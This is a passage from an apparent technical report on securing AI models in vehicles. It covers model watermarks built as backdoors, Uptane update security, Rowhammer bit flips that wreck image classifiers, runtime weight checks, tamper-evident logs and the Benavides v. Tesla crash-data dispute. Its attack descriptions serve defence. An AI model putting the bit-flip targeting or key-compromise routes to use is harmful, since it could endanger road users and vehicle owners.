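Checking every input and processing step provides good evidence for a navigation database but much weaker evidence for a model's learned weights, so a model also needs tests of how it behaves. A surveyor can measure a runway again and compare the result with the database, but no outside measurement can show that a weight should be 0.37. The database supplier can also correct one coordinate without changing the others. A developer that corrects a label has to retrain the model, which may then behave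 differently in scenes unrelated to the mistake.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

A thief won't keep the provenance record, so an owner who suspects theft needs evidence in the model itself. A watermark is a hidden mark that the owner adds, usually during training. Some watermarks are patterns in the weights, which the owner can check only with access to the suspect model's weights. Others are secret responses to chosen inputs, which the owner can check by querying the model.

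For example, an owner trains a traffic-sign reader to give secret, wrong answers to 20 strange images. If an unrelated model would match each secret answer one time in ten, its chance of matching at least 12 of the 20 is about one in 17 million. Twelve matches are therefore strong evidence of copying, even if retraining has erased the other eight. The owner should sign and date a hash of the images and answers before releasing the model. Otherwise, a company accused of copying it could say that the owner searched afterwards for images on which the two models happened to agree.

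Watermarks of this kind are backdoors, which can survive a good deal of retraining, as the one in Liao and colleagues' lane detector did. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi et al., 2018) found that watermarks in image classifiers also survived ordinary further training, especially if the owner had added them from the start.

A thief who tries to remove the watermark has better methods. *SoK: How Robust is Image Classification Deep Neural Network Watermarking?* (Lukas et al., 2022) tested a range of watermarks against many removal attacks and found that none was robust in practice. Training a new model on the stolen model's answers is a particular problem, because the thief never queries the stolen model with the secret images, so the copy may never learn the secret answers. Watermarks are therefore more likely to catch a careless thief than a competitor with its own engineers.

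A fingerprint uses peculiarities that the model already has, so the owner doesn't need to change the model. The owner finds unusual inputs, often ones where the model is close to changing its answer, and checks whether the suspect model gives the same odd responses. Retraining can shift these responses and weaken the match. Fingerprints can also lead to false accusations, because two companies that start from the same public model may share some peculiarities without either having copied the other. The owner should first test the fingerprint on other models with the same starting point.

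For a driving model, a fingerprint has the advantage of not requiring a deliberate backdoor in the car. A developer that prefers a watermark should choose a trigger that no road camera could plausibly record, such as a full frame of coloured static. It should also tell its safety testers about the trigger, or they may report it as an attack.

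## Software updates and tampering with deployed models

After testing a model and recording where it came from, a developer still has to deliver it to the vehicles. During delivery, an attacker could replace the model, substitute an older version or stop it from arriving. Even after the model is safely installed, an attacker may be able to change its weights in the computer's memory, where its digital signature no longer protects them.

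### From approval to activation

A release begins when staff approve a specific bundle of weights, code and settings. The approval should identify the bundle by its hash, since someone could otherwise swap the file between the last test and the signing. A signing service then checks the approval and signs the bundle. An attacker who can get a false request past this service doesn't need to steal the private key, because the service will sign the attacker's bundle with it.

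Vehicles download the signed bundle over a mobile network or Wi-Fi, or a workshop loads it from a USB drive. Anyone who controls part of the route can alter the bundle, delay it or block it, and can read it unless the developer has encrypted it. Checking the signature reveals alterations but doesn't detect or prevent delays.

The on-board computer then checks the signature, hash and length. It also checks that the model suits its hardware and is newer than the installed one. Someone who has already defeated secure boot can remove these checks.

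If the bundle passes, a carefully designed system copies it to spare storage and keeps the old model. Once the vehicle has parked, the computer restarts with the new model and tests it on a few stored images with known answers. If the answers are wrong or the computer fails to start, the system goes back to the old model. An attacker could exploit this by making a good update fail, for example by cutting the power at the right moment, so that the vehicle keeps a version with a known flaw. The vehicle should therefore report failed installations as well as successful ones.

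### How Uptane divides the work

Uptane is an open standard for updating software on the computers in ground vehicles. It dates from 2016, and *Contextualizing Security and Privacy of Software-Defined Vehicles* (2024) reports that its adoption has grown since. Its designers assumed that attackers would sometimes break into a server or steal a key, and designed the system so that doing so once isn't enough to install software of their choice.

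The standard requires two repositories, which are servers that hold updates and signed information about them. The image repository holds the update files. People manage it manually and change it perhaps once or twice a month, so they can keep its most important keys offline, for example on a USB stick in a safe deposit box. The director repository specifies which files each vehicle should install. It must respond to vehicles at any hour, so a program signs its instructions with keys kept online. The vehicle's main computer accepts a file only if both repositories list it with the same length and hash.

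Each repository divides its signing among four roles. The numbers below are examples from Uptane's deployment guidance.

| Role | What it signs | Image repository | Director repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys of all four roles | 5 of 8 keys, offline | 5 of 8 keys, offline |
| Targets | Each file's name, length and hash | 3 of 4 keys, offline | 1 key, online |
| Snapshot | Version numbers of the current Targets lists | 1 of 2 keys, online or offline | 1 key, online |
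| Timestamp | Which Snapshot is the latest | 1 of 2 keys, online or offline | 1 key, online |

The signature threshold "3 of 4" means that a vehicle rejects the list unless it is signed with at least three of the four keys. If a thief had an independent 1% chance of stealing each key in a given year, the chance of stealing at least three that year would be about four in a million. The risk is higher if all four key holders work in the same office or use the same brand of device. A threshold doesn't help with the director's online keys, because someone who takes over the server can use every key on it.

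Every signed list also has a version number and an expiry date. The guidance suggests expiry periods of about a year for Root and about a day for the director's other lists. To replace a Root key, the developer needs enough signatures from both the old and new sets of keys, so each vehicle can verify the change using keys it already trusts.

*Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (2025) describes a project that mathematically verified security properties of vehicle-side code that follows the standard. The code ran in a trusted execution environment on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer. Such a proof can rule out certain coding mistakes, but it cannot prevent a carmaker from storing its offline keys insecurely.

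### A stolen online key

An attacker who breaks into the director repository and gains access to its online keys could sign an instruction telling every car to install a malicious driving model. Each car's main computer would look for the same file in the image repository, find no matching entry and reject the instruction. To add an entry, the attacker would need three of the four offline Targets keys.

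Attacking through a supplier can be easier, because the carmaker may let a supplier sign its own files. An attacker with a supplier's key could publish a malicious file if she also controlled the image repository and its Snapshot and Timestamp keys were online. If she also controlled the director, she could install the file. Although this takes three separate compromises, a carmaker that buys its driving model from a supplier should still require more than one supplier signature.

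Uptane lets less powerful computers in the vehicle check only the director's Targets list. An attacker who has the key that signs this list, and who can send messages on the vehicle's internal network, could install anything on those computers. A computer that runs a driving model should make the full set of checks, since it is powerful enough to do so.

Even with full checks, the attacker can still choose among the files listed in the image repository. She could combine versions that don't work together, or send the whole fleet an experimental model meant for 100 test cars. It is safer to keep test models in a separate repository that ordinary cars don't trust.

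To recover, the developer uses the offline Root keys to revoke the stolen keys. Uptane also recommends bringing the vehicles to a dealer, both for a safety inspection and because their weaker computers can't securely replace keys over the air. This could take months for a million cars.

### An old version offered as new

An old model's signature remains valid even after someone finds a flaw in the model. In a rollback attack, the attacker offers that model as an update. To prevent this, the developer raises a release counter with each version, and a car running version 12 rejects version 9. The counter must match in both repositories, so an attacker can't relabel version 9 as version 13 with a stolen director key alone.

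*Secure OTA Software Updates in Connected Vehicles* (2019) cites two earlier papers that found Uptane vulnerable to rollback because the car didn't check updates properly during installation. The current Uptane standard includes a comparison of release counters during installation. However, it only recommends that developers supply a counter, so a carmaker could omit the counter and still comply with the standard.

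The version counter doesn't protect a car that never received version 12. It also fails if the owner can open the computer and restore an old copy of its storage, including the counter, unless the chip stores the number where it can only increase. Uptane leaves physical attacks of this kind out of scope.

Counters also complicate legitimate rollbacks. If version 12 makes the car brake badly, the developer can't simply resend version 11. It has to publish the old weights as version 13, after checking that they don't bring back an old security flaw. Counters can also block the fallback copy stored in the car. If the chip raises its permanent counter before the new model is known to work, a failed update could leave the car with no version it is allowed to run. But an attacker can force the car back to the old model at any time if the chip never raises the counter. A reasonable compromise is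 to raise it after the first few successful drives.

### Updates withheld

An attacker who can't install anything may still keep a vehicle on a flawed model by blocking its connection, which signatures can't prevent. The attacker can also keep sending the last valid set of signed lists, which is harder to notice because the vehicle appears to be up to date. Expiry dates limit how long this works. If the director's lists expire after a day, a replayed set fails the next day and the vehicle can report an error. The standard also requires vehicles to monitor download speed, since an attacker could stretch one download over weeks.

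Expiry dates depend on a trustworthy clock. Setting the clock back makes expired lists look current, and setting it far ahead makes the vehicle reject all valid lists as expired. Uptane's guidance advises against taking the time from GPS, because attackers often fake civilian GPS signals.

An attacker who steals the director key can withhold updates much more easily, by signing a new list every day that contains no updates. Under the standard, a vehicle that receives an empty list should normally stop checking, without looking in the image repository. A developer could reduce this risk by having vehicles check the repository once a week anyway and report any newer model they find. The attacker might block that report too, but the vehicle's silence would then give the developer a reason to investigate.

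A car parked underground for a month also loses contact, so the developer needs a policy for vehicles that miss updates. Disabling every car with an expired list would let an attacker with a radio jammer immobilise a whole street of cars. It is safer to warn the owner first and, after several weeks, switch off only the functions with known flaws.

### Aircraft and ships

Airlines load software under closer supervision. Suppliers issue it as "loadable software parts", each with a part number, like a pump or a valve. The industry standard ARINC 665 sets the format and includes codes for detecting damaged files, while ARINC 835 gives guidance on digital signatures. Maintenance staff load the part on the ground, check the part number read from the computer against the one approved for that aircraft, and record the work before the next flight.

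Someone who stole a signing key would find it hard to change a whole fleet overnight, because staff load software onto each aircraft separately. But a fake software part with an approved part number could get past the mechanic, so the signature and the part-number check cover different risks. Private cars have no comparable maintenance staff, but a bus or train operator with its own depots could copy more of this practice.

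Shipping has a close equivalent in electronic charts. Under the International Hydrographic Organization's S-63 scheme, suppliers sign and encrypt their charts, and the ship's chart display checks the signature before loading them. Each ship also receives permits that unlock the charts only on its own equipment, much as a developer can encrypt a model's key separately for each vehicle. Chart updates have sequence numbers, so the display can detect a missing update.

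### Releasing slowly and fixing quickly

A valid signature shows that a key holder approved a file, but evidence of its safety has to come from tests done before signing. Uptane's scope excludes malware inside a trusted package and attacks on the systems that build packages. A legitimate update can also be unsafe, for example if a new detector gives pedestrians lower confidence scores and the old threshold then discards more of those detections.

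Developers can look for such problems by running the new model in the vehicle without giving it control. The new model receives the same camera images as the current one, and the computer records where the two disagree. In the earlier example, the camera allowed 33.3 milliseconds per picture, and the current system used 26, including 16 for the model. The remaining 7.3 milliseconds per picture would be enough to run the new model on about one picture in three. This kind of trial can't show how other drivers would have reacted to the new model's decisions, because the vehicle doesn't act on them.

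The next stage gives the new model control of a small group of vehicles. Suppose it has a fault that appears on average once in 100,000 kilometres, and each car drives 40 kilometres a day. A test group of 1,000 cars covers 40,000 kilometres a day, so it has a 95% chance of showing the fault within about seven and a half days. A release to a million cars would produce about 400 faults on the first day. If the fault appears only once in 10 million kilometres, the same 1,000 cars would need about two years to reach a 95% chance of showing it. The developer therefore has to keep monitoring for faults as the release widens.

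A limit on release speed protects against attackers as well as mistakes, but only if the attacker can't remove it. An attacker who takes over the director can remove a limit set in its software. The developer could instead put the schedule in the lists that people sign offline, with a start date for each group of cars, and have every car refuse to install the model before its date. An emergency release could skip the schedule if it had more signatures than usual.

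Releasing an update slowly leaves cars exposed for longer when the update fixes a security flaw. If 1% of cars receive it in the first week, another 9% in the second and the rest in the third, 90% of the fleet waits two weeks. During that time, an attacker can compare the old and new files to find out what the developer fixed. Uptane lists this among attackers' likely goals. Encrypting the update makes this harder, but anyone who can open one of the first cars to be updated may still manage it. *Contextualizing Security and Privacy of Software-Defined Vehicles* notes that frequent updates also increase operational risk and the number of places to attack.

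The conflict is smaller if the developer handles software fixes separately from changes to the weights. A repair to the program that opens model files needn't change any weights, so the developer can replay thousands of recorded scenes, confirm that the driving decisions are identical, and release the repair within days. A fault in the weights requires retraining, which should follow the full schedule. In the meantime, the developer can switch off the affected function or reissue older weights under a new number. Legal approval may add time for changes that fall under UN Regulation 156, which covers vehicle software updates, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*.

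### Flipped bits in memory

These checks all apply to files, but a running model uses a copy of its weights in memory. Memory stores each bit as an electric charge that leaks away, so the hardware rewrites every row of bits many times a second. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows so rapidly that bits in nearby rows flip before the next rewrite. This can change the weights in memory without changing the signed file in storage.

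In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to do this on a separate graphics card, an Nvidia RTX A6000 with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory. They found eight bits they could flip and used some of them to attack five image classifiers that stored each weight in 16 bits. The table gives the share of images each model identified correctly before and after one of the most damaging flips.

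| Model | Before | After one flipped bit |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% |

One bit can do this because of how computers store fractions. A 16-bit number has one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the remaining digits:

value = ± 2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024)

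Flipping the top bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and dominates the layer's output. Flipping bits among the last ten barely changed the accuracy.

The accuracies in the table are the worst results from 50 attempts per model. In each attempt, the attackers shifted the model's position in memory so that the weak bit fell on a different weight. On average, eight attempts were enough to ruin a model. The attackers also had to run their own program on the same graphics card. That is plausible on a shared cloud server running a traffic forecast, but in a car they would first have to break into the computer. The attackers found no bit flips on two other Nvidia cards, an A100 and a laptop RTX 3080.

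These tests ran with error-correcting memory switched off. It stores extra check bits that let the hardware repair one flipped bit in each small block of data and detect two. Turning it on would have stopped the attack, but it would also have used about 6.5% of the memory and slowed AI programs by 3% to 10%.

Error correction is now a weaker defence. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) hammered the important rows harder and got between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four Nvidia workstation cards, compared with 16 for the earlier attack. Some blocks had two or three flipped bits, too many to repair. On an A6000 with error correction on, the attack caused about one unrepairable error an hour, and each one disabled the card until it was reset. The card took about 10 milliseconds to stop after detecting an error, and in that time the researchers used the corrupted data to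 take full control of the computer. An attacker with that control could presumably rewrite any model weights on it.

Neither team tested a vehicle's computer. NVIDIA's *DRAM Error-Correcting Code* states that error correction on the company's vehicle platform is on by default in production safety builds and off in development and non-safety builds. A carmaker should therefore check which kind of build its cars run.

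The best evidence of how flipped bits would affect driving comes from simulation. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, flipped two bits at a time in the model used by openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. Random flips caused no collisions. When the researchers chose the most harmful bits and flipped them at a dangerous moment, 24.5% of 400 simulated drives ended in a forward collision and 61% in a side collision. Random faults, such as those caused by cosmic rays, therefore look much less dangerous than deliberate ones.

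The simulated attacker could flip any bit in the weights, whereas a Rowhammer attacker can flip only bits at weak spots in the memory. Error correction would repair both flips if they fell in different blocks. If they fell in the same block, the hardware would detect the error and the car could begin a safe stop. Zhao and colleagues left tests on real vehicles to future work.

### Checking weights while the model runs

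A computer can also keep checking the weights after start-up. The simplest method is to hash the whole model repeatedly and compare the result with the signed value. Hashing a 4-gigabyte model at 2 gigabytes a second takes two seconds, during which a car moving at 30 metres a second travels 60 metres. Researchers have therefore looked for checks that need less computation and can run on each part of the model as the processor loads it.

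*RADAR* (2021) describes a method that divides the weights into small groups and computes a total for each, adding or subtracting each weight according to a secret key. Suppose a group contains 5, −3, 8 and 2, and the key gives the signs +, −, −, +. The total is 5 + 3 − 8 + 2 = 2. If an attacker flips the top bit of the 8, it becomes −120 and the total becomes 130. Without the key, she doesn't know which second flip would cancel the first and hide the change. The method stores only two bits from each total, in on-chip memory that Rowhammer can't easily reach.

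*HASHTAG* (2021) describes a similar check that computes a one-byte hash for each selected layer. It needs at most 257 bytes of storage per layer, so checking 20 layers takes about 5 kilobytes. The method detected every attack in its tests, and the paper describes the added running time as negligible. But a one-byte hash has only 256 possible values, so an attacker who changes many weights could match it by luck.

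These tests come closest to vehicle hardware because they ran on a Jetson TX2, which has the same chip as Tesla's older Autopilot computers. However, the board ran research models, not a carmaker's software.

A newer method, described by Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026) in *SANAI*, can also repair the weights. It hides check bits in the least important digits of the weights, so the model takes up no more memory. In one test, 500 chosen bit flips reduced an image classifier's accuracy to 10.1%, and the repair restored it to 94.9%. The team also designed a circuit that detects flips as the weights load, without slowing the processor, and estimated that it would add 0.41% to the area of a small AI chip. They designed it with engineering software and have not built the chip.

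Hiding the check bits slightly changes the weights, so a developer would have to do it before the final safety tests and signing. The vehicle also needs the secret key to read the check bits, so anyone who opens its computer has another key to look for.

If a check detects altered weights but cannot repair them, the computer can reload the damaged layer from the signed file, which takes about 50 milliseconds for 100 megabytes at 2 gigabytes a second, and discard any decision made with the altered weights. If the same weights change again soon afterwards, the cause is probably an attack or a failing memory chip, and the vehicle should stop safely instead of reloading them indefinitely.

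## Audit logs and access to evidence after accidents

When a vehicle stops because someone has altered its AI model's weights, the operator still has to find out who did it and whether the same person gained access to other vehicles. Similar questions arise after a crash, a leaked clip or a stolen model, and the operator can answer them only with records made beforehand.

| Question | What to record |
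|---|---|
| Who opened which data? | Account, file hash, time, assigned task, and whether the person viewed or copied the file |
| Who exported weights? | Requester, approver, file hash, size and destination |
| Which model ran in which vehicle? | Vehicle, hash of the signed bundle, time of activation, and any return to an older version |
| What did the vehicle do before the event? | Sensor data, the model's outputs, the driver's inputs, and the commands sent to the steering and brakes |

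The hashes connect these records. Suppose a car brakes hard on an empty road. Its event record contains the hash of the model it was running, the installation log shows which other cars have that model, and the provenance record shows what data it was trained on. If the event record gives only "version 12", an investigator can't rule out that someone had replaced the model file.

The clocks also have to agree, because a one-second difference between the camera's clock and the brake's can make a late reaction look prompt.

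### A log that reveals tampering

An insider who misuses data may also edit the log. A hash chain makes this visible by including in each entry the hash of the one before, so that every hash depends on the whole history up to that point:

h_i = H(entry_i, h_{i−1})

The example below uses a toy hash simple enough to check by hand. Starting from a hash of zero, each step multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number of files in the new entry, and keeps the last three digits. A real hash covers every character of the entry, and nobody can practically find a different entry that gives the same result.

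| Entry | Event | Files | Stored hash | Hash if entry 2 says 4 files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Engineer opens clips | 12 | 012 | 012 |
| 2 | Contractor copies clips | 40 | 124 | 088 |
| 3 | Engineer exports model files | 3 | 871 | 619 |
| 4 | Labeller opens clips | 25 | 122 | 358 |

If the contractor later changes 40 to 4, anyone who recomputes entry 2 gets a hash of 88 instead of the stored 124. If he replaces that hash as well, entry 3 no longer matches. To hide the edit, he has to replace every later hash, which changes the last one from 122 to 358.

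Deleting the end of the log takes less work. If the engineer who exported the model deletes entries 3 and 4, the log ends at entry 2 with a hash of 124. The remaining entries are still consistent, so nothing in the log shows that any are missing.

Both tricks fail if someone else holds a copy of the latest hash and its entry number. An outside auditor who has "entry 4, hash 122" stored on their own server will reject a log that ends in hash 358 or has only two entries. The auditor needs a new copy often, because an insider can still remove entries added since the last one. A vehicle without a mobile signal can't send its latest hash, so it should keep the hash in protected storage on the chip until it reconnects.

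A hash chain also can't reveal an event that the system never logged, or show that an employee borrowed a colleague's login. It can prove that entries are missing, but the auditor can recover them only from copies.

### Whether anyone reads the logs

Public cases suggest that many organisations read their logs late. Apple found Wang's alleged downloads when it reviewed its logs after his last day, and Valeo noticed nothing for almost 11 months. In the number-plate cases, reporters sometimes found the misuse before the police did. The typical delay is probably shorter than in court cases, because a theft that a company stops on the first day rarely leads to a lawsuit.

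Broader figures on detection times come from outside transport. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reported that intruders detected in 2024 had been inside its clients' systems for a median of 11 days, down from 416 in 2011. In 57% of the 2024 cases, the victim first heard about the intrusion from an outsider. Ransomware gangs shorten the median because they announce themselves to demand payment. Someone quietly copying model weights would not, so model theft would probably take longer than 11 days to detect.

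Reading every log entry isn't feasible. If 2,000 employees each open 50 clips a day, the log grows by 100,000 entries daily. A program that flags one entry in a thousand produces 100 alerts, and at ten minutes each, checking them takes two people about a full working day. Narrow rules are more useful, such as an alert for any export without a matching approval, or for heavy copying by someone who has resigned.

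Companies need to keep logs for longer than it takes to detect misuse. If Valeo had deleted its logs after 90 days, they would have been gone by the time it needed them. Lawsuits take even longer, and the best-known dispute over a car's crash data began with a request made four years after the crash.

### Benavides v. Tesla

At 9:14 p.m. on 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles an hour (100 km/h) and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

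The car's computer then assembled a "collision snapshot", a package of data showing what its systems had detected and planned. The *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) describes the normal process. The computer compresses the package and sends it to Tesla over the air. Tesla's system indexes it by the number of the Autopilot computer, unpacks it, and spreads the files across servers, where a trip number identifies them. Tesla can use these files to make an "augmented video" of what the car perceived.

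The Washington Post article *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, by Thadani and Siddiqui, reports that on the night of the crash, Tesla's servers received the snapshot and automatically sent the car a confirmation. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice. A manager on the Autopilot team later testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the central database too.

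About two months later, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator, David Riso, took two computers from the wreck to a Tesla service centre, in a meeting that one of Tesla's lawyers had arranged. They were the media unit behind the central screen and the Autopilot unit, which held the snapshot. A technician copied some data from the media unit onto Riso's USB drive and told him the data was corrupted. The technician said under oath that he never switched on the Autopilot unit, but Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that the unit had transmitted data during the visit. Switching on the Autopilot unit could have started a software update that overwrote the deleted snapshot.

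Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla in 2021, and in May 2023 the plaintiffs began asking for the crash data and an augmented video. Tesla found footage from the forward cameras and some diagnostic logs, but no snapshot. It searched for the computer's number and the trip number, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the package. At a hearing in May 2024, it told the court it had no more log data.

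The plaintiffs obtained the two computers from the Highway Patrol that August. They hired a specialist known online as greentheonly, who had spent years recovering data from damaged Teslas. Thadani and Siddiqui report that Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot unit to see what it held, and that greentheonly strongly objected. He worked instead from a forensic copy, an exact duplicate of the unit's storage. In October 2024, he found the snapshot within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it.

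Tesla then accepted that it had held the data on its servers all along. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, called the company "clumsy" and blamed a "perfect storm", but denied that it had hidden anything. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had deceived them for years, and asked the judge, Beth Bloom, either to rule for them outright or to treat the car's defect as proven. In April 2025, she refused both requests. She found that Tesla had been negligent, but was not persuaded that it had wilfully withheld the data or deliberately tried to destroy it. She ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of obtaining the snapshot.

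Her order doesn't settle why Tesla's searches failed. A tamper-evident log could have helped a great deal by showing when the package arrived and which person or program later removed anything. Without one, the court had to judge Tesla's intentions from depositions about events five years earlier.

Both sides used the recovered data. It showed that the car detected a vehicle about 170 feet (52 metres) ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet (35 metres), roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact at 62 miles an hour. The plaintiffs also said that radar data in the logs showed the parked car from more than 350 feet away, or nearly four seconds before impact. They argued that the car should have warned McGee. Smith told the jury that the same video proved McGee could have reacted if he had been watching the road.

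In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla's share of the compensation came to about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer.

In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that the data dispute had unfairly turned the jury against it. Judge Bloom had ruled the handling of the data irrelevant to punitive damages, but let the plaintiffs argue that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the alleged defects. Tesla quoted one of the plaintiffs' experts, who told the press that she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. That is only her impression, but it suggests that losing track of evidence can cost a manufacturer a lot of money even when a judge finds no bad faith.

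Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Judge Bloom let the verdict stand in February. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* describes a July brief in which Florida, Alabama and Georgia supported Tesla. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) records another brief supporting Tesla and lists the appeal as pending as of August 2026.

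Electrek also states that the trial judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations, but this seems to confuse two cases. The October order came from a Florida state judge in a separate lawsuit over vehicle test records. According to CleanTechnica (2025), Tesla produced 123,000 pages in that case in July 2025, long after orders issued in 2023. The judge found that Tesla had wilfully or deliberately disregarded those orders. *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case* (Bolado, 2025) reports that the format made the records "virtually useless to the plaintiffs".

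### What standard recorders would have shown

Most new cars have an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of readings when the car detects a crash. Cars approved under the UN rules for automated lane keeping need a separate data store, which records whether the driver or the system was in control. Airliners carry two recorders, one for flight data and one for cockpit sound.

| Recorder | What it keeps | How much | Who usually reads it |
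|---|---|---|---|
| Car event data recorder | Speed, pedals, seat belts, airbags | In the US, traditionally 5 seconds before the crash | Police, insurers and experts, with commercial tools |
| Automated-driving data store | When the system started, stopped or asked the driver to take over, and when the driver overrode it | 2,500 events, or about six months of use | Depends on national law |
| Flight data recorder | Position of controls, speed, height, engine readings and much else | At least 25 hours | Accident investigators |
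| Cockpit voice recorder | Speech, alarms and background noise | 2 hours, or 25 on many newer aircraft | Accident investigators |

In December 2024, the US road safety regulator adopted a rule to extend the event recorder's recording time from five seconds to 20. Even a 20-second recording would have shown McGee's speed and pedal use but not what the cameras captured. The automated-driving store records the software version in use at each event, which helps to identify the model, but it contains no images either. It also wasn't designed for driver-assistance systems like Autopilot, which leave the driver responsible throughout. Only the snapshot could show that the car had detected the pedestrian.

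A standard record of what a car's model detects needn't be large. If the car lists 100 objects in each frame, at 40 bytes per object and 30 frames a second, 30 seconds of data takes up 3.6 megabytes. The list would leave out anything the model failed to detect, so investigators would also need the camera footage.

Aviation's main advantage over road transport is its rules about who reads the recorder. Investigators from a public agency open it in their own laboratory, and the manufacturer's engineers advise them but don't decide what to release. The law also protects cockpit recordings from routine publication, so pilots have less reason to object to being recorded. Road transport can't fully copy this system because American police report about six million crashes a year, far more than any such agency could investigate.

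After a road accident, the manufacturer is often the first to say publicly what happened. Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* reports that after a Model 3 hit a house and killed Martha Avila in 2026, a Tesla vice-president posted on X that the driver had pressed the accelerator "all the way to 100%". Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigation agency, later found the same about the pedal in what appears to be the same crash. Tesla's statement seems to have been right, but until the agency reported, outsiders had to rely on the word of a company with an interest in the outcome.

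### Keeping thieves out and letting investigators in

The specialist succeeded because he could read a copy of the Autopilot unit's storage. Encrypting that storage with a key bound to the chip would keep a competitor from reading a copy, but it would also have stopped the specialist. He told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened its controls, and that he could not extract the data if a similar accident happened today. An expert could try glitching the chip to break in, as the Berlin researchers did, but the other side would then ask what else the expert had changed.

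Manufacturers have reasonable grounds for restricting access to these computers. A method that experts can use to unlock a wrecked car's computer will probably also work for a thief with a stolen car. The recordings also show passers-by who never agreed to appear in them, and an outsider may misread unfamiliar data. In the Benavides case, Tesla described the specialist's recovery methods as "unconventional and untested".

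Researchers reply that closed systems leave the manufacturer to check its own work. The Berlin team made this argument about privacy violations and security flaws, and it applies equally to crashes. Outsiders with access also found data that Tesla's own engineers had missed.

The victims have the strongest case, in my view of the evidence, because they depend on a search by the company they are suing.

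Judge Bloom's finding of negligence supports them, because evidence can evidently disappear for years without anyone intending to hide it. The owners' position is less certain. A driver may need the data to prove that she braked, or may want nobody to see it, so giving the owner sole control would not protect the people she hit.

Encrypting the crash record and the model with different keys removes much of the conflict between protecting the model and giving investigators evidence. Investigators rarely need the model's weights to learn what the car detected, and a hash is enough to identify the model. Deciding who holds the key to the crash record is harder.

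One answer is to divide it among independent custodians, so that any two of three can open a record together. The car can do this with a straight line. Suppose the key is 7 and the car picks a random slope of 3. The line's heights at positions 1, 2 and 3 are 10, 13 and 16, and the car encrypts one of these numbers for the manufacturer, one for the accident agency and one for a custodian that the courts appoint. The agency and the custodian, with 13 and 16, can work out that the slope is 3 and trace the line back to 7 at position zero. Either number alone fits any key. (Real systems use much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps around, so that a single share reveals nothing at all.)

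With this arrangement, the Highway Patrol could have had the snapshot opened in 2019 without Tesla's help, if someone had copied the storage before switching the computer on. But the custodians would become targets, because a thief who robbed two of them could read any crash record he obtained. The custodians would also have to stay in business for as long as the cars are in use.

Signed exports help show whether a manufacturer has withheld or altered crash data. The car signs the snapshot when it creates it and sends the hash to both the manufacturer and an independent register. The hash reveals nothing about the crash except that a record exists. If the manufacturer later reports that the car sent nothing, the plaintiffs can point to the register entry. If it produces a file, they can check whether anyone has altered it. In Key Largo, the only evidence of this kind was in the wrecked car.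 However, anyone who extracts the car's signing key can forge a signature.

Investigator-only access would let accredited people open the computer in a read-only mode that doesn't start its normal software. This is the simplest remedy for police and accident agencies, and with it Riso would not have had to visit the service centre. It helps victims less, because they may need a court order before their own experts can see anything. Official users can also misuse access, as they did in the number-plate searches, so the system should record each use in a log that the investigator can't edit.

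These remedies help only if someone outside the company can interpret the files. American rules already require carmakers to ensure that a tool for reading their event recorders is on sale, and under international guidance, shipowners should keep the decoding instructions for their voyage recorders available. A similar duty for collision snapshots would require manufacturers to publish the file format, but not the model that produced the data.

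## Legal and certification requirements

No single law governs the security of transport AI. In much of the world, a carmaker needs type approval before it can sell a vehicle. This is official certification that the vehicle's design meets the rules, and it now covers cybersecurity. Aviation, rail and shipping have their own rules. Nearly all of these rules treat an AI model as ordinary software or data. The main exception is the EU's AI Act, which has duties that cover data poisoning and attacks on a model's confidentiality, but most of the Act does not apply to cars, trains or aircraft.

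### Road vehicles

The main binding rule is *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the agreement under which the EU, Britain, Japan and others share vehicle rules. The United States is not a party to that agreement. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles, and federal cybersecurity guidance for cars is voluntary.

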